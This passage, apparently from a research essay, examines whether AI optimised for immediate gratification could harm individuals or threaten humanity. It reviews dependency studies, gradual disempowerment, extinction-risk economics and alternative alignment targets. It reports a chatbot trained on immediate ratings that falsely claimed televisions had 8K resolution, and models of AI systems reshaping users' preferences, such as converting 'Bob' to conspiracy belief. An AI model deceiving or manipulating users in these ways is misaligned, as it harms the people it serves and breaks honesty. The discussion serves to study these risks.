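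Some people struggle to control their use of AI. In conversations that Sharma and colleagues classified as showing severe dependency, users asked Claude whether to shower or eat first and became distressed at the thought of reaching a message limit. Whether this is a distinct addiction is disputed, and a 2026 critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* finds that existing studies do not establish one.

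The closest official diagnosis for compulsive AI use is gaming disorder. The World Health Organization's definition requires that a person has lost control over gaming, puts it ahead of other interests and continues despite the harm. The pattern must seriously impair their life and will normally have lasted at least a year. A month-long trial is too short to establish such a pattern, and chat logs seldom show what the rest of a person's life is like.

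A high score on an addiction questionnaire may not indicate harm. In a 2025 commentary, *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, Víctor Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues argued that researchers had adapted scales for "ChatGPT addiction" from those for other addictions without good evidence that high scorers suffered serious harm. A programmer who uses ChatGPT all day, thinks about it often and is annoyed when it breaks down could score highly while doing well at work. People can also depend on a chatbot because of another problem, such as depression or isolation, which would need its own treatment.

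The trial by Kirk and colleagues doesn't settle the matter. Participants grew more attached without any benefit to their health, but the trial found no clear harm to health from warmth. The warmest version created less attachment than the moderate one, whereas larger doses of addictive drugs usually create more dependence. The researchers suggest that the main danger for most people may be losing time they could have spent on something better, which the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues also found.

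The evidence is strongest for immediate effects. Randomised experiments have shown that flattery makes people more confident that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to apologise, and that some kinds of help from AI reduce how much people learn from a task. People have also grown more attached to warm chatbots in controlled studies, although only one large trial has found this while enjoyment fell. People feel less lonely after a conversation with a chatbot, but studies have found no consistent benefit over weeks. No one knows how years of use affect people's friendships, judgement or mental health. To find out, researchers would need to persuade a randomly chosen group to avoid chatbots for years, which becomes harder as more people use them.

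## From harm to individuals to the survival of humanity

The harms researchers have measured so far are mostly small, such as a little less willingness to apologise or a lower mark in an exam. According to Premise 5, such harms threaten human survival at sufficient scale. Adding them up isn't enough to show this. If chatbots made everyone sleep an hour less each night, the total loss would be enormous, but humanity would still exist. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) reserve the word "existential" for losses from which humanity could never recover its full potential, as opposed to catastrophes that affect billions of people but allow eventual recovery.

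A popular product could lead to a loss of that kind in at least three ways. People might withdraw into pleasure and stop having children or looking after themselves. They might lose control of an economy that no longer needs them. Or they might each buy things that slightly increase a risk to everyone.

### Withdrawal into pleasure

Turchin and Denkenberger describe in detail how reward stimulation could kill people. They conclude that wireheading would not inevitably end in starvation and think other mechanisms matter more.

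The fastest harm is drug overdose, which killed about 72,000 Americans in 2017, roughly 2.6% of all deaths that year. Electrical stimulation of the reward system should carry less of this risk, because it wouldn't suppress breathing as opioids do. Harm from self-neglect is slower. Intense stimulation may also dull people's response to everything else, leaving them depressed and even less inclined to look after themselves. Birth rates could fall because drugs reduce people's interest in having children or because artificial partners replace human ones. Turchin and Denkenberger also worry that if people used engineered yeast to brew drugs at home, the same equipment could produce toxins or viruses, which might kill people who had never taken the drugs.

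Heroin kills many of its users without endangering the species, because most people never try it. Turchin and Denkenberger therefore list what would make a stimulus dangerous to the whole world:

- It spreads as information, or needs only materials that are easy to get.
- It is simple to use.
- It tempts users towards ever stronger doses.
- It gives users a reason to recruit others.
- It seems harmless at first, and its long-term effects become clear only after it is widespread.
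- It overwhelms attempts at control, as alcohol did in the United States during Prohibition.
- It comes with an ideology that justifies using it.

Whether a stimulus threatens humanity's survival also depends on how quickly it kills. People would avoid one that killed within days, and societies would have time to adapt to one that took centuries.

An AI companion meets some of these conditions better than heroin does. Anyone with a phone can use one, and early use does no obvious harm. But there is less evidence that its use escalates. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people became more attached to warm chatbots but enjoyed them less over time, which casts doubt on whether such a product could keep most of humanity using it for a lifetime, as it would have to.

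Turchin and Denkenberger think that reward technology alone is "very unlikely" to cause extinction, because it is hard to imagine everybody doing the same thing at the same time. They also think that a variety of artificial pleasures offers some protection, because someone who moves between them is living something like an ordinary life, whereas several pandemics at once would be worse than one. They find it more plausible that widespread wireheading would contribute to a society's collapse, which could later lead to extinction.

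Most pleasures also depend on somebody's work. If everyone retreated into virtual worlds, nobody would maintain the power stations, and the virtual worlds would shut down. Turchin and Denkenberger mention plants engineered to produce drugs as an exception, since these could keep growing after a collapse. An economy run entirely by AI systems would be another, because it could entertain people indefinitely without human work.

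### Would natural selection prevent it?

A falling birth rate would take a long time to end the species. Suppose women have 1.4 children on average, when about 2.1 would keep the population steady. Each generation is then two-thirds the size of the one before. A population of eight billion would take about 39 generations, or nearly 1,200 years, to fall to a thousand.

Miller points out, as do Turchin and Denkenberger, that people who resist the temptation would leave more descendants over such a long period. Suppose that 5% of people resist, that women in this group have three children on average, and that all children take after their parents. The population would then fall to about 3.2 billion after four generations, start to recover, and pass eight billion again in the ninth.

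This recovery requires enough children to share their parents' resistance. With three children per woman, at least 70% must do so, or the resistant group will shrink too. The resistance would also have to work against products that didn't exist when the parents were young. Someone who inherits an indifference to video games may still be captivated by whatever replaces them. Turchin and Denkenberger consider time the main uncertainty, since selection takes generations and technology can change in a few years.

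In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that even if selection works, it may not preserve the things that make life worth living, because evolution favours whatever reproduces most successfully. He imagines human minds that run on computers and can copy themselves quickly. Minds that spent time on humour, love and art could lose out to copies that only worked. In another scenario, minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs until nothing conscious is left. Bostrom concludes that only a world order able to act as a single agent could reliably prevent such outcomes.

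Selection could therefore keep humanity's descendants from dying from the pursuit of pleasure, but it could also leave them without any pleasure. They would survive, but it's hard to see how this would serve the interests of future people. The same competition could also begin without copied human minds if AI systems did the work instead.

### An economy that no longer needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system rebelling. The argument starts with why economies serve people now. Someone in a rich country can buy a coffee every morning because farmers, shippers and baristas earn money by supplying it. Most customers can pay for it because other people pay for their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers.

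People sometimes steer this system on purpose, for example by boycotting a company, but more often they do it just by buying what they want. Their work also gives them influence, because employers need workers who are fit and willing to turn up, and workers can strike.

Both kinds of influence would weaken if AI systems could do nearly all work more cheaply. Wages would fall, so workers would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make things for them. A company that required human oversight would tend to lose business to faster rivals that didn't. Governments now need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police, but they would depend on them less. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI companies to those of oil-rich states, which can more easily neglect their citizens.

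Gratification plays a small part in this account, because even people with excellent self-control would lose their wages if machines could do their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues do note that AI systems could produce superstimuli much more powerful than today's social media. They also note that harmful ideas and habits used to have a natural limit, because a community that they ruined could no longer pass them on. AI systems could keep spreading such ideas whatever happened to the people who held them.

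In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people would be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the more severe one, absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses would outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Entertainment could still be cheap, including pleasure-inducing drugs and virtual worlds full of AI characters, so people might be able to afford superstimuli but not enough food.

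Only absolute disempowerment would directly threaten human survival. Kulveit and colleagues would also call permanent relative disempowerment an existential catastrophe, even if everyone lived long and comfortable lives, because humanity would have lost the power to choose its future.

For this to happen, AI would have to replace nearly all human labour, and property and political rights would have to stop protecting people who no longer work. Many pensioners live well without paid work because the law protects their savings and the state pays them a pension. If everyone owned a share of the AI companies, profits could replace wages. Kulveit and colleagues reply that relying on the state to redistribute wealth makes people dependent on a government that no longer needs them. The evidence from oil-rich states is mixed. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, but its democracy was already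 stable, and most Norwegians still work and pay taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues rely on mechanisms and historical parallels, which are better evidence that such a loss of control is possible than that it is likely. They expect the pressures to reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers, for instance, can use the money to lobby against laws that would protect those workers.

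*Gradual Disempowerment* also conflicts with premise 5 in one respect. According to the premise, the danger comes from people's demand for gratification. In the paper, consumer demand helps keep people safe, and the danger is that it will lose influence. Even someone who spends every evening with a flattering chatbot is paying for part of the economy to serve a human, although it may serve that person badly.

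### Survival as a public good

People could also endanger humanity without being short-sighted or losing control of anything. Protection from extinction is a public good because nobody can be excluded from it and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. Markets usually supply too little of such goods because each buyer pays the full cost of what they buy but gets only a tiny part of the benefit.

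Suppose that buying a certain AI product adds one in ten billion to the risk of human extinction, because the money helps to pay for more dangerous systems. This number is invented. To put a price on the risk, economists use the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people pay to avoid small chances of dying. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death implicitly values their life at $10 million. At that value, the buyer's own expected loss from the purchase is

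$10,000,000 / 10,000,000,000 = $0.001,

or a tenth of a cent. The expected loss across all eight billion people is $8 million.

If the product is worth $20 more to the buyer than it costs, buying it is in their own interest, even if they know the exact risk and care as much about next year as about today. But if a billion people each buy it once, the risk of extinction rises by almost ten percentage points. Each buyer gains $20 but faces an expected loss of nearly $1 million.

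This argument depends only on a market that rewards useful products and a risk that the price leaves out. It doesn't rely on premises 1, 2 or 4, so it holds even if the product is an excellent medical adviser that its users would endorse after any amount of reflection.

In theory, a little concern for strangers would be enough to stop the purchase. A buyer who gave each stranger's life 1/400,000 of the weight they gave their own would count the worldwide loss as about $20 and have no reason to buy. Most people probably care about strangers more than that. But in practice, nobody can tell buyers how much risk a purchase adds, and they may reasonably suspect that the company would build its next system without their money.

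*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct from social alignment. An AI system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it pursues the goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects. In the paper's example, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network and finds that it increases political polarisation. If this dismays him, the system has failed at direct alignment, because he gave it too narrow a goal. If he knows about the polarisation and keeps running the system, it is doing what he wants and has failed only at social alignment.

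The medical adviser could be perfectly aligned with its user and still be socially misaligned. Training AI systems on people's reflective preferences instead of their first reactions would therefore not solve the problem if each system still considered only its own user.

Korinek and Balwit acknowledge that people in a society disagree about many things, so there is no complete ranking of outcomes for an AI system to follow. But they think people almost everywhere agree on some points, including that AI should be safe enough to avoid human extinction. They suggest taxing activities that do some good but harm others, and banning those that are too harmful. In the invented example, a tax equal to the harm would be $8 million per purchase, which amounts to a ban.

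### What people support as citizens

Opinion polls suggest that many people want more caution about AI than they exercise as customers. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Yet millions of Americans use AI products without checking how carefully the companies test their models.

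These people may be both consistent and sincere, because a law would bind everyone, whereas one customer's refusal would change almost nothing. The students who wanted TikTok gone but wouldn't quit alone were in a similar position. But answering a pollster requires no sacrifice, and the Gallup question covered data security as well as safety, so the result doesn't show how much people would give up to reduce the risk of extinction.

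Asteroid defence provides a test based on actual spending. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 60% of Americans said asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA and only 9% said NASA shouldn't do it. She then estimates how much the United States has spent to protect each life. She assumes that about $3 billion of spending lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. In a population of 340 million, that saves about 4,080 lives on average, at around $0.75 million each. Her benchmark for the value of a life is $7.5 million, ten times as much.

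The calculation is rough because it depends on a guess that the programme halved the risk. Chevalier suggests that spending may be low because people find tiny probabilities hard to judge, or don't think extinction is as bad as the sum of all the individual deaths. Countries may also be relying on each other to pay. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and the rest of the world spends almost nothing.

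Governments should still find it easier than individual buyers to act on a shared risk. Of the $8 million in the invented example, about $340,000 falls on Americans, and even a country of five million people would bear $5,000. Both amounts far exceed the buyer's $20 gain, so a government that cared only about its own citizens would want to stop the purchase. But real AI systems could also bring economic growth and military power. Chevalier warns that if some countries restrict AI, others may see an advantage in going faster, a problem that doesn't arise with asteroids.

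### How much risk would be worth taking?

The gain from AI considered so far has been a $20 product. If AI made everyone vastly richer, some risk of extinction might be acceptable even to a planner who counted everybody's losses. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) tries to work out how much risk would be acceptable.

In his simplest model, society can run an advanced AI for *T* years. Consumption grows at a rate *g* while it runs, and humanity survives with probability e^(−δ*T*), where δ is the annual risk of extinction. A planner chooses *T* to maximise

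e^(−δ*T*) · *u*(*c*),

where *u*(*c*) is the well-being, or utility, that a person gets from consumption *c*. Death has a utility of zero.

The answer depends heavily on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists often measure this with a number γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last. Jones sets today's American consumption at 1 and chooses the functions so that a year of life is worth six years' consumption, in line with American estimates. This gives

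*u*(*c*) = 6 + ln *c* for γ = 1

*u*(*c*) = 7 − 1/*c* for γ = 2.

Both equal 6 today. As consumption grows, the first rises without limit, but the second can never exceed 7.

The planner should run the AI until a year of life is worth *g*/δ years' consumption. Jones sets growth, *g*, at 10% a year and the annual risk of extinction, δ, at 1%, so the ratio is 10. If γ is 1, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times as rich and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is about 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, the ratio falls to 5, and the planner never starts the AI at either value of γ. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

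His second model replaces the annual risk with a one-time risk taken when society adopts the AI. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that the planner would accept. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| γ | For 10% annual growth | For unlimited consumption at once | For 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
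| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, even unlimited consumption would raise utility only from 6 to 7. If people would otherwise stay at 6 forever, the gain would justify a risk of at most one in seven, or about 14%. Ordinary growth would provide half the gain anyway, once later years are discounted, so the acceptable risk falls to 7.1%.

Longer lives change the result much more than extra wealth does. In the model, halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and extra years of life don't lose their value as extra consumption does. A patient planner who cared little about luxury might therefore accept a large risk of extinction in exchange for cures for cancer and heart disease, so people who support fast AI development aren't necessarily seeking immediate gratification.

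Giving more weight to the future can make the planner either more or less cautious. With γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same. If the death rate halves, it raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too. Many people would reject a gamble with a 91% chance of preventing those generations from existing. Jones acknowledges, as a related limitation, that his planner treats a 10% chance of everyone dying as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people.

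Jones's planner can also enforce a decision, which buyers in a market can't. Even if everyone agreed that they should accept at most a 2% risk, each buyer could still gain from one more purchase after the total risk had passed 2%. They probably wouldn't agree on a limit either. Jones points out that poorer people gain more from extra consumption and so have more reason to accept the risk.

### The desire to survive

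One objection to premise 5 is that survival is one of the things people want most. They buy safer cars, take medicine they dislike and accept lower pay for less dangerous work. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that, at $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head in the United States. In most of the cases he considers, it would be worth spending at least 1% of national income a year to reduce the risk from AI, even if future generations were given no weight. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the distant future.

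This objection is strong against the idea that most people would knowingly choose pleasure over staying alive. It also suggests that an AI system built to serve everything people want, including to live, would have good reason to be cautious about extinction. A system that learned only from ratings and purchases would miss much of that desire, because people rarely get the chance to express a preference for humanity's survival through what they rate or buy.

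The objection is much weaker against the public-good problem. If people valued their lives twice as highly, the buyer's expected loss in the example would rise from a tenth of a cent to two-tenths, and the buyer would still choose the product. A strong desire to survive gives people a reason to support laws and treaties, but it has almost no effect on what they buy.

The figures also measure people's desire to stay alive themselves, so they don't measure concern about a slow fall in births, which would kill nobody. The couple who prefer video games to children may wear seat belts, eat well and pay for excellent medical care. These choices don't show whether they would give up anything so that there are still people in the year 3000.

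## Alternatives to immediate preference as a target

Purchases and ratings give people few chances to express concern for future generations, or even for their own sleep. Developers could therefore give AI systems some other target. To compare possible targets, suppose a user who lives alone asks an assistant to keep them company until 3 a.m. every night. They enjoy the conversations and rate them highly, but they have to get up at seven and are tired at work. Over several months, they stop returning their friends' calls.

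Gabriel's 2020 paper lists six possible targets, which the table applies to this user.

| Target | What the assistant would do | Where a developer could find evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Talk until 3 a.m. | The request itself |
| Expressed intentions | Talk until 3 a.m., or until the user feels less lonely, if that is what they meant | The request, its context and follow-up questions |
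| Revealed preferences | Talk until 3 a.m., and later if the user tends to stay | Logs and ratings |
| Informed preferences | Whatever the user would choose if they foresaw the tiredness and the lost friendships | Later judgements, or predictions of them |
| Interests or well-being | Talk for as long as it does the user good overall | Sleep, health, relationships, questionnaires |
| Values | What is morally right, counting the neglected friends too | Moral argument, or a fair procedure for settling disagreements |

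Targeting instructions, intentions or revealed preferences would lead to much the same outcome. Targeting informed preferences, well-being or values could lead to a different one, but a developer can't observe any of these directly in a log. Gabriel favours values. Because people won't agree on one true morality, he thinks the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair.

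### Asking people after they know the outcome

The smallest change would be to keep ratings but collect them later. However, waiting is slow, and it would be wrong to give people bad advice just to see how it turns out. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate the outcome instead. In their main experiment, a chatbot advises a simulated customer, who decides what to buy. A language model then works out what happens next, such as the customer finding that the new television lacks the resolution they needed. The simulated customer rates the chatbot only after this.

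Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the chatbot can raise its rating by making that prediction more optimistic. In the hindsight version, a model generates the outcome without access to the chatbot's sales talk. The model may be inaccurate, but the chatbot can't raise its rating by making it less accurate.

Liang and colleagues scored customers 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. Customers who bought a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price they paid, so paying $800 when $600 would have been enough scored 0.75. As they trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, its ratings rose while its customers' average score fell below zero, worse than if they had all bought nothing. One such chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Training on hindsight ratings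 raised both the ratings and the scores.

The researchers then tested two trained chatbots with 200 real people, who were shopping for products with features the researchers had assigned.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
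| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The honesty also carried over to other subjects. Hindsight training covered only shopping, but it improved the model's average score on a standard test for invented facts from 0.44 to 0.50. Flattery barely changed, falling from 0.685 to 0.667 on a measure where lower is better.

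Shopping is an easy case for this method because the researchers decided what each participant needed and could check a single fact to see whether they had got it. For the user who talks until 3 a.m., a simulation would have to cover the next day's work and the slow loss of friends. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations. The timing of the question also matters, because a year later the user may have stopped missing their friends.

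### Surveys and long-term value

Companies that run video and social media feeds have been trying to measure more than clicks for over a decade. YouTube moved from counting views to counting watch time in 2012, and later added surveys. In 2021 Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, explained that the company asked some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counted only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". It then trained a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. An AI company could do the same by asking a sample of users the next day whether a conversation was worth the time.

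Asking people what they want gives different results from watching what they do. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) studied Twitter's algorithm for ranking posts by expected engagement. It showed people more political posts that expressed anger and hostility than a chronological feed did, and people did not prefer the political posts it selected. Ranking by what users said they wanted to see reduced the hostility, although it may also have shown them more of their own side's opinions.

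Most measures of "long-term value" aren't based on surveys, however. According to Denton and colleagues, recommender systems usually measure it by retention or sustained engagement, which can rise because of addiction as easily as satisfaction. A user who comes back every night for a year would count as a complete success, even if they were addicted.

### Measuring well-being directly

Questionnaires about people's lives come closer to measuring well-being. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that companies follow up with volunteers days or weeks after a conversation, using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, on which people rate their agreement with five statements about their lives. Companies would first use the answers to evaluate models and train on them only after checking that they were valid.

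The trials of AI users so far suggest that any differences would be small. Suppose that one version of an assistant raises life satisfaction by 0.05 standard deviations more than another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual level of significance, a company would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 6,300

people using each version. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily recruit them. But the result would arrive weeks later and describe the average user. It would not show which of several hundred replies had made the difference, or whether this particular user should go to bed.

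Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to turn such slow evidence into a training signal, each requiring more resources than the one before. The first is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone live with uncertainty instead of resolving it too soon. The second is to train a model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The third is to collect the outcomes themselves and prefer conversations that people regret less. Their example is someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest likes them. "They're probably just busy" is a harmless reply on any one evening, but weeks of such replies can lead the person to put off looking honestly at the situation.

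A single score also hides conflicts between different parts of a good life. Denton and colleagues divide well-being into thinking and learning, relationships, emotions, and a person's sense of identity and control. The nightly conversations may relieve the user's loneliness while weakening their friendships, so somebody has to decide how much each counts. An assistant trained on questionnaires could also raise the score by persuading people to expect less from life. If it convinced a user that friends matter less than people think, the user might report being completely satisfied.

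### What people would want if they knew more

Some philosophers would ignore the user's answers and ask what the user would want if they were better informed. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a version of this, called coherent extrapolated volition, for a superintelligent AI acting on behalf of all humanity. The AI would do what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box B would go against his request but get him the diamond he wants.

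The word "coherent" limits what the AI may do. Yudkowsky wanted it to act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and to hold back where they conflict or where the extrapolation is too uncertain. Such an AI would probably try to prevent human extinction, which very few people would want however long they reflected, but it might give no guidance on how late a lonely person should stay up.

Applying the idea to one user raises a difficulty that the diamond example doesn't. If the user were more the person they wished to be, they might have plenty of friends and no wish to talk to an assistant at 3 a.m. But that idealised person's wishes are a poor guide to what would help the user now. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton suggested asking what the idealised person would want their actual self to want, which is closer to asking for advice. The answer might be for the assistant to talk with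 the user for an hour and then help them plan a visit to a friend.

Nobody can observe an idealised version of a user, so a developer would have to predict what that person would want. The prediction would depend on which facts the developer supplied, the order in which they were supplied, and which of the user's traits the developer treated as faults to remove. A developer who thought late nights were unhealthy could build that view into the procedure without noticing.

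### Norms that come with a role

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences are the wrong starting point, because they leave out much of what people value and because people often form them on the spot from values they can't put on a single scale. They propose aligning an AI system with norms suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and letting the people the system affects negotiate those norms.

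People already judge one another by what their roles require. A concierge who helps a guest at 3 a.m. is doing a good job, and so is a helpline volunteer who stays on the line, but a close friend who never mentioned the missed sleep would be a poor friend. Professional codes, complaints and public consultation provide evidence about what a role requires, so a developer wouldn't need a theory of the user's deepest wishes.

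One problem is that no human role is a precedent for a companion that is always available and owned by a company. A company could also choose the role with the fewest obligations, by marketing a product as entertainment when its users treat it as a friend. And the people most affected may disagree about what the assistant should do. A user's friends might want it to mention them, while the user might consider that none of their business.

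### When the assistant changes what people want

So far the user's wishes have mostly stood still while the assistant tried to serve them. A year of nightly conversation could change those wishes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse what happens when it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries to make a sum of rewards as large as possible, with one fixed rule for scoring what happens. They add a label, θ (theta), for the person's state of mind, so that the system maximises

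*R*_θ(step 1) + *R*_θ(step 2) + *R*_θ(step 3) + …

and someone has to decide which state of mind does the scoring.

In their main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob would initially score each showing at −100, but the first one turns him into a believer, who scores each later one at +100. After three showings the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, so a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's scores, each given by Bob as he is at the time, will convert him. No policy is best by the standards of both the original and the converted Bob, because the original would never want to see conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them, and the converted Bob always would.

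Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing who does the scoring. The table applies them to the user who talks until 3 a.m.

| Whose judgement counts | How it could go wrong for this user |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It pays to turn them into someone who loves talking at 3 a.m. |
| The person at the end | Any amount of influence is fine if they end up pleased |
| The person at the start | A wish from their loneliest month binds them for years |
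| The person they would have become without the AI | The assistant gets no credit for helping them grow beyond that |
| The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how their preferences develop | It may be unable to do much, even to encourage them to call a friend |
| The person at the next step only | It agrees every night, and the nights add up |
| One version of the person that someone has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick |
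| All versions, each of whom must find the result at least as good as having no AI | The assistant may have to do nothing |

Coherent extrapolated volition is one way of serving the version of a person that someone has picked as correct. Carroll and colleagues point out that maximising one version's wishes can even lead the person away from that version. They adapt an example from Parfit in which a man's great ambition is to be a poet, but living as one would make him hate it. An AI system that served his ambition faithfully would push him into poetry and keep him there.

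The last row, ParetoUD, is their own proposal. It would rule out converting Bob. In the 3 a.m. case it might still allow something useful, because the user at midnight and the user the next morning could both prefer an hour's conversation to none. But the more the different versions of a person disagree, the less the assistant is allowed to do, and in several of their examples it isn't allowed to do anything.

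This analysis also complicates the most natural remedy for short-sighted training, which is to have AI systems plan further ahead. Doing so prevents some harms. A feed that optimises only for the next click will show clickbait, while one that plans further ahead will account for the viewer's loss of trust. But changing a person takes time, and a longer horizon gives a system time both to do it and to benefit from it. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple model with two possible sets of preferences, in which a person who moves to the second can't return to the first. If the changed person would be more satisfied on average than the original could ever be, a system that adds up satisfaction moment by moment and plans far enough ahead will always change them. Training an assistant to maximise a year's ratings instead of tonight's could therefore make it more manipulative.

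### Judging the future by present values

Hibbard had addressed the same problem nine years earlier. In 2001 he had suggested rewarding AI systems for signs of human happiness, such as smiles and tone of voice, and he later accepted that such a system might alter people so that they smiled more. His remedy is a utility function with three arguments:

*u*(*history*, *standpoint*, *outcome*)

The history is what the AI has observed so far, from which it learns a model of each person. The outcome is a possible future. The standpoint is the time at which people judge that future, which Hibbard fixes at the present. The AI can't ask real people about every possible future, so it shows each one to its models of them as an interactive simulation, and each model scores it between 0 and 1. The AI then combines the scores, preferably, in Hibbard's view, with a formula that gives more weight to improvements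 for people whose scores are low.

Suppose the user's scores would change like this over a year of late nights:

| | Talking until 3 a.m. | Sleeping |
|---|---|---|
| The user before the habit | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| The user after a year of it | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An AI that used the later scores could reach 0.8 by creating the habit. Hibbard's AI would use the earlier scores, give that future only 0.3, and encourage sleep. It gains nothing by changing the user, because it doesn't use the changed user's scores. But if the AI first met the user after the habit had formed, the same formula would lead it to protect the habit.

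Hibbard thinks it would be a catastrophe if AI systems ran the world by outdated values, and asks whether anyone would want to live by the prejudices of past centuries. His AI must therefore relearn people's values regularly, whether or not its current values favour doing so. The AI would have no reason to change people on purpose, but because it relearns, any change it caused by accident would become the standard for its next decision. Carroll and colleagues add that relearning may not undo a bad change, since the converted Bob will ask to stay as he is.

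The choice of who does the scoring also affects future people. Hibbard counts only the people who exist when the AI makes its decision, so that it can't raise its score by creating new people who are easy to please. Future generations then matter only as much as living people care about them, and if everyone alive stopped caring whether humanity continued, the AI would give its survival no weight.

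### Serving intentions while choices disappear

An assistant might leave the user worse off even if it never misled them or pursued its own interests. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that AI systems that faithfully serve people's intentions will tend to reduce their agency, defined as having several worthwhile goals to choose from and being able to achieve them. People's surroundings partly shape their intentions, and a powerful AI system becomes a large part of those surroundings. Simple, predictable wishes are easier to satisfy than complicated ones, so a system that gets better at satisfying wishes may drift towards simplifying them. People may not notice they are losing control, because they can still feel in control.

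They illustrate this with a simulation. A person repeatedly chooses among four options that give the same reward on average. Random events make each option's value drift, but the person keeps using all four over 10,000 choices. The researchers then add an AI adviser that recommends whichever option looks best and slightly raises its value. Each increase is only one two-hundredth the size of the random influences, but the increases all push the same way, and the person ends up choosing one option almost every time. Giving the adviser a fixed picture of the person's original values slows this but doesn't prevent it.

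Mitelut and colleagues got this result because they made the adviser in their simulation raise the value of whatever it recommended. It shows that a small, consistent push can outweigh much larger random ones, but not that real assistants push this way. The person in the simulation also collects more reward than before, so anyone who thinks the change was bad must value the lost options for some reason other than reward. People give up options when they marry or settle on a career, often gladly. The case of the user who asked for company each night and received it looks worse, because that user ended up with fewer friends without ever choosing to.

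Mitelut and colleagues would add a separate term for agency to an AI system's goal:

maximise [how well the action serves the person's intention + its effect on everyone's agency]

The agency term adds up the value of the goals open to each person, with an extra penalty for any goal that becomes less attainable, so that a large gain in one part of life can't easily make up for a loss in another. Estimating this for everyone an action affects would be extremely difficult, so the paper suggests checking actions against basic human rights as a practical substitute. It also argues that AI systems will increasingly have to make these judgements, because people will be unable to foresee the effects. An assistant that refused to talk at 3 a.m. to protect the user's agency would be overriding one of the choices that make up that agency.

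### Proposals from 2026 and the companies' own rules

To avoid overruling anybody, Anderson and colleagues want every provider to offer at least one mode optimised for users' long-term well-being, and to let users decide whether to turn it on. Users could also choose a role for the assistant. A concierge would keep talking until three in the morning. A collaborator would help the user think about how they spend their nights. A coach would challenge the user, briefly explain why in terms of their stated goals, and let them override it. Ordinary preference training would remain the default for tasks such as coding and summarising.

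Denton and colleagues mostly diagnose the problem rather than propose a method. They ask developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and by which values, but they don't want to replace immediate preferences with one fixed idea of welfare. They also note that researchers who follow people over months usually publish after the model has been released, and that these findings rarely reach the teams that train the next one.

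Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the premise that an AI system can't avoid influencing what people want, and so propose limits on how it may do so. The system would try to improve people's lives under five constraints:

- It may not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
- The person, looking back, must not regret the result too much.
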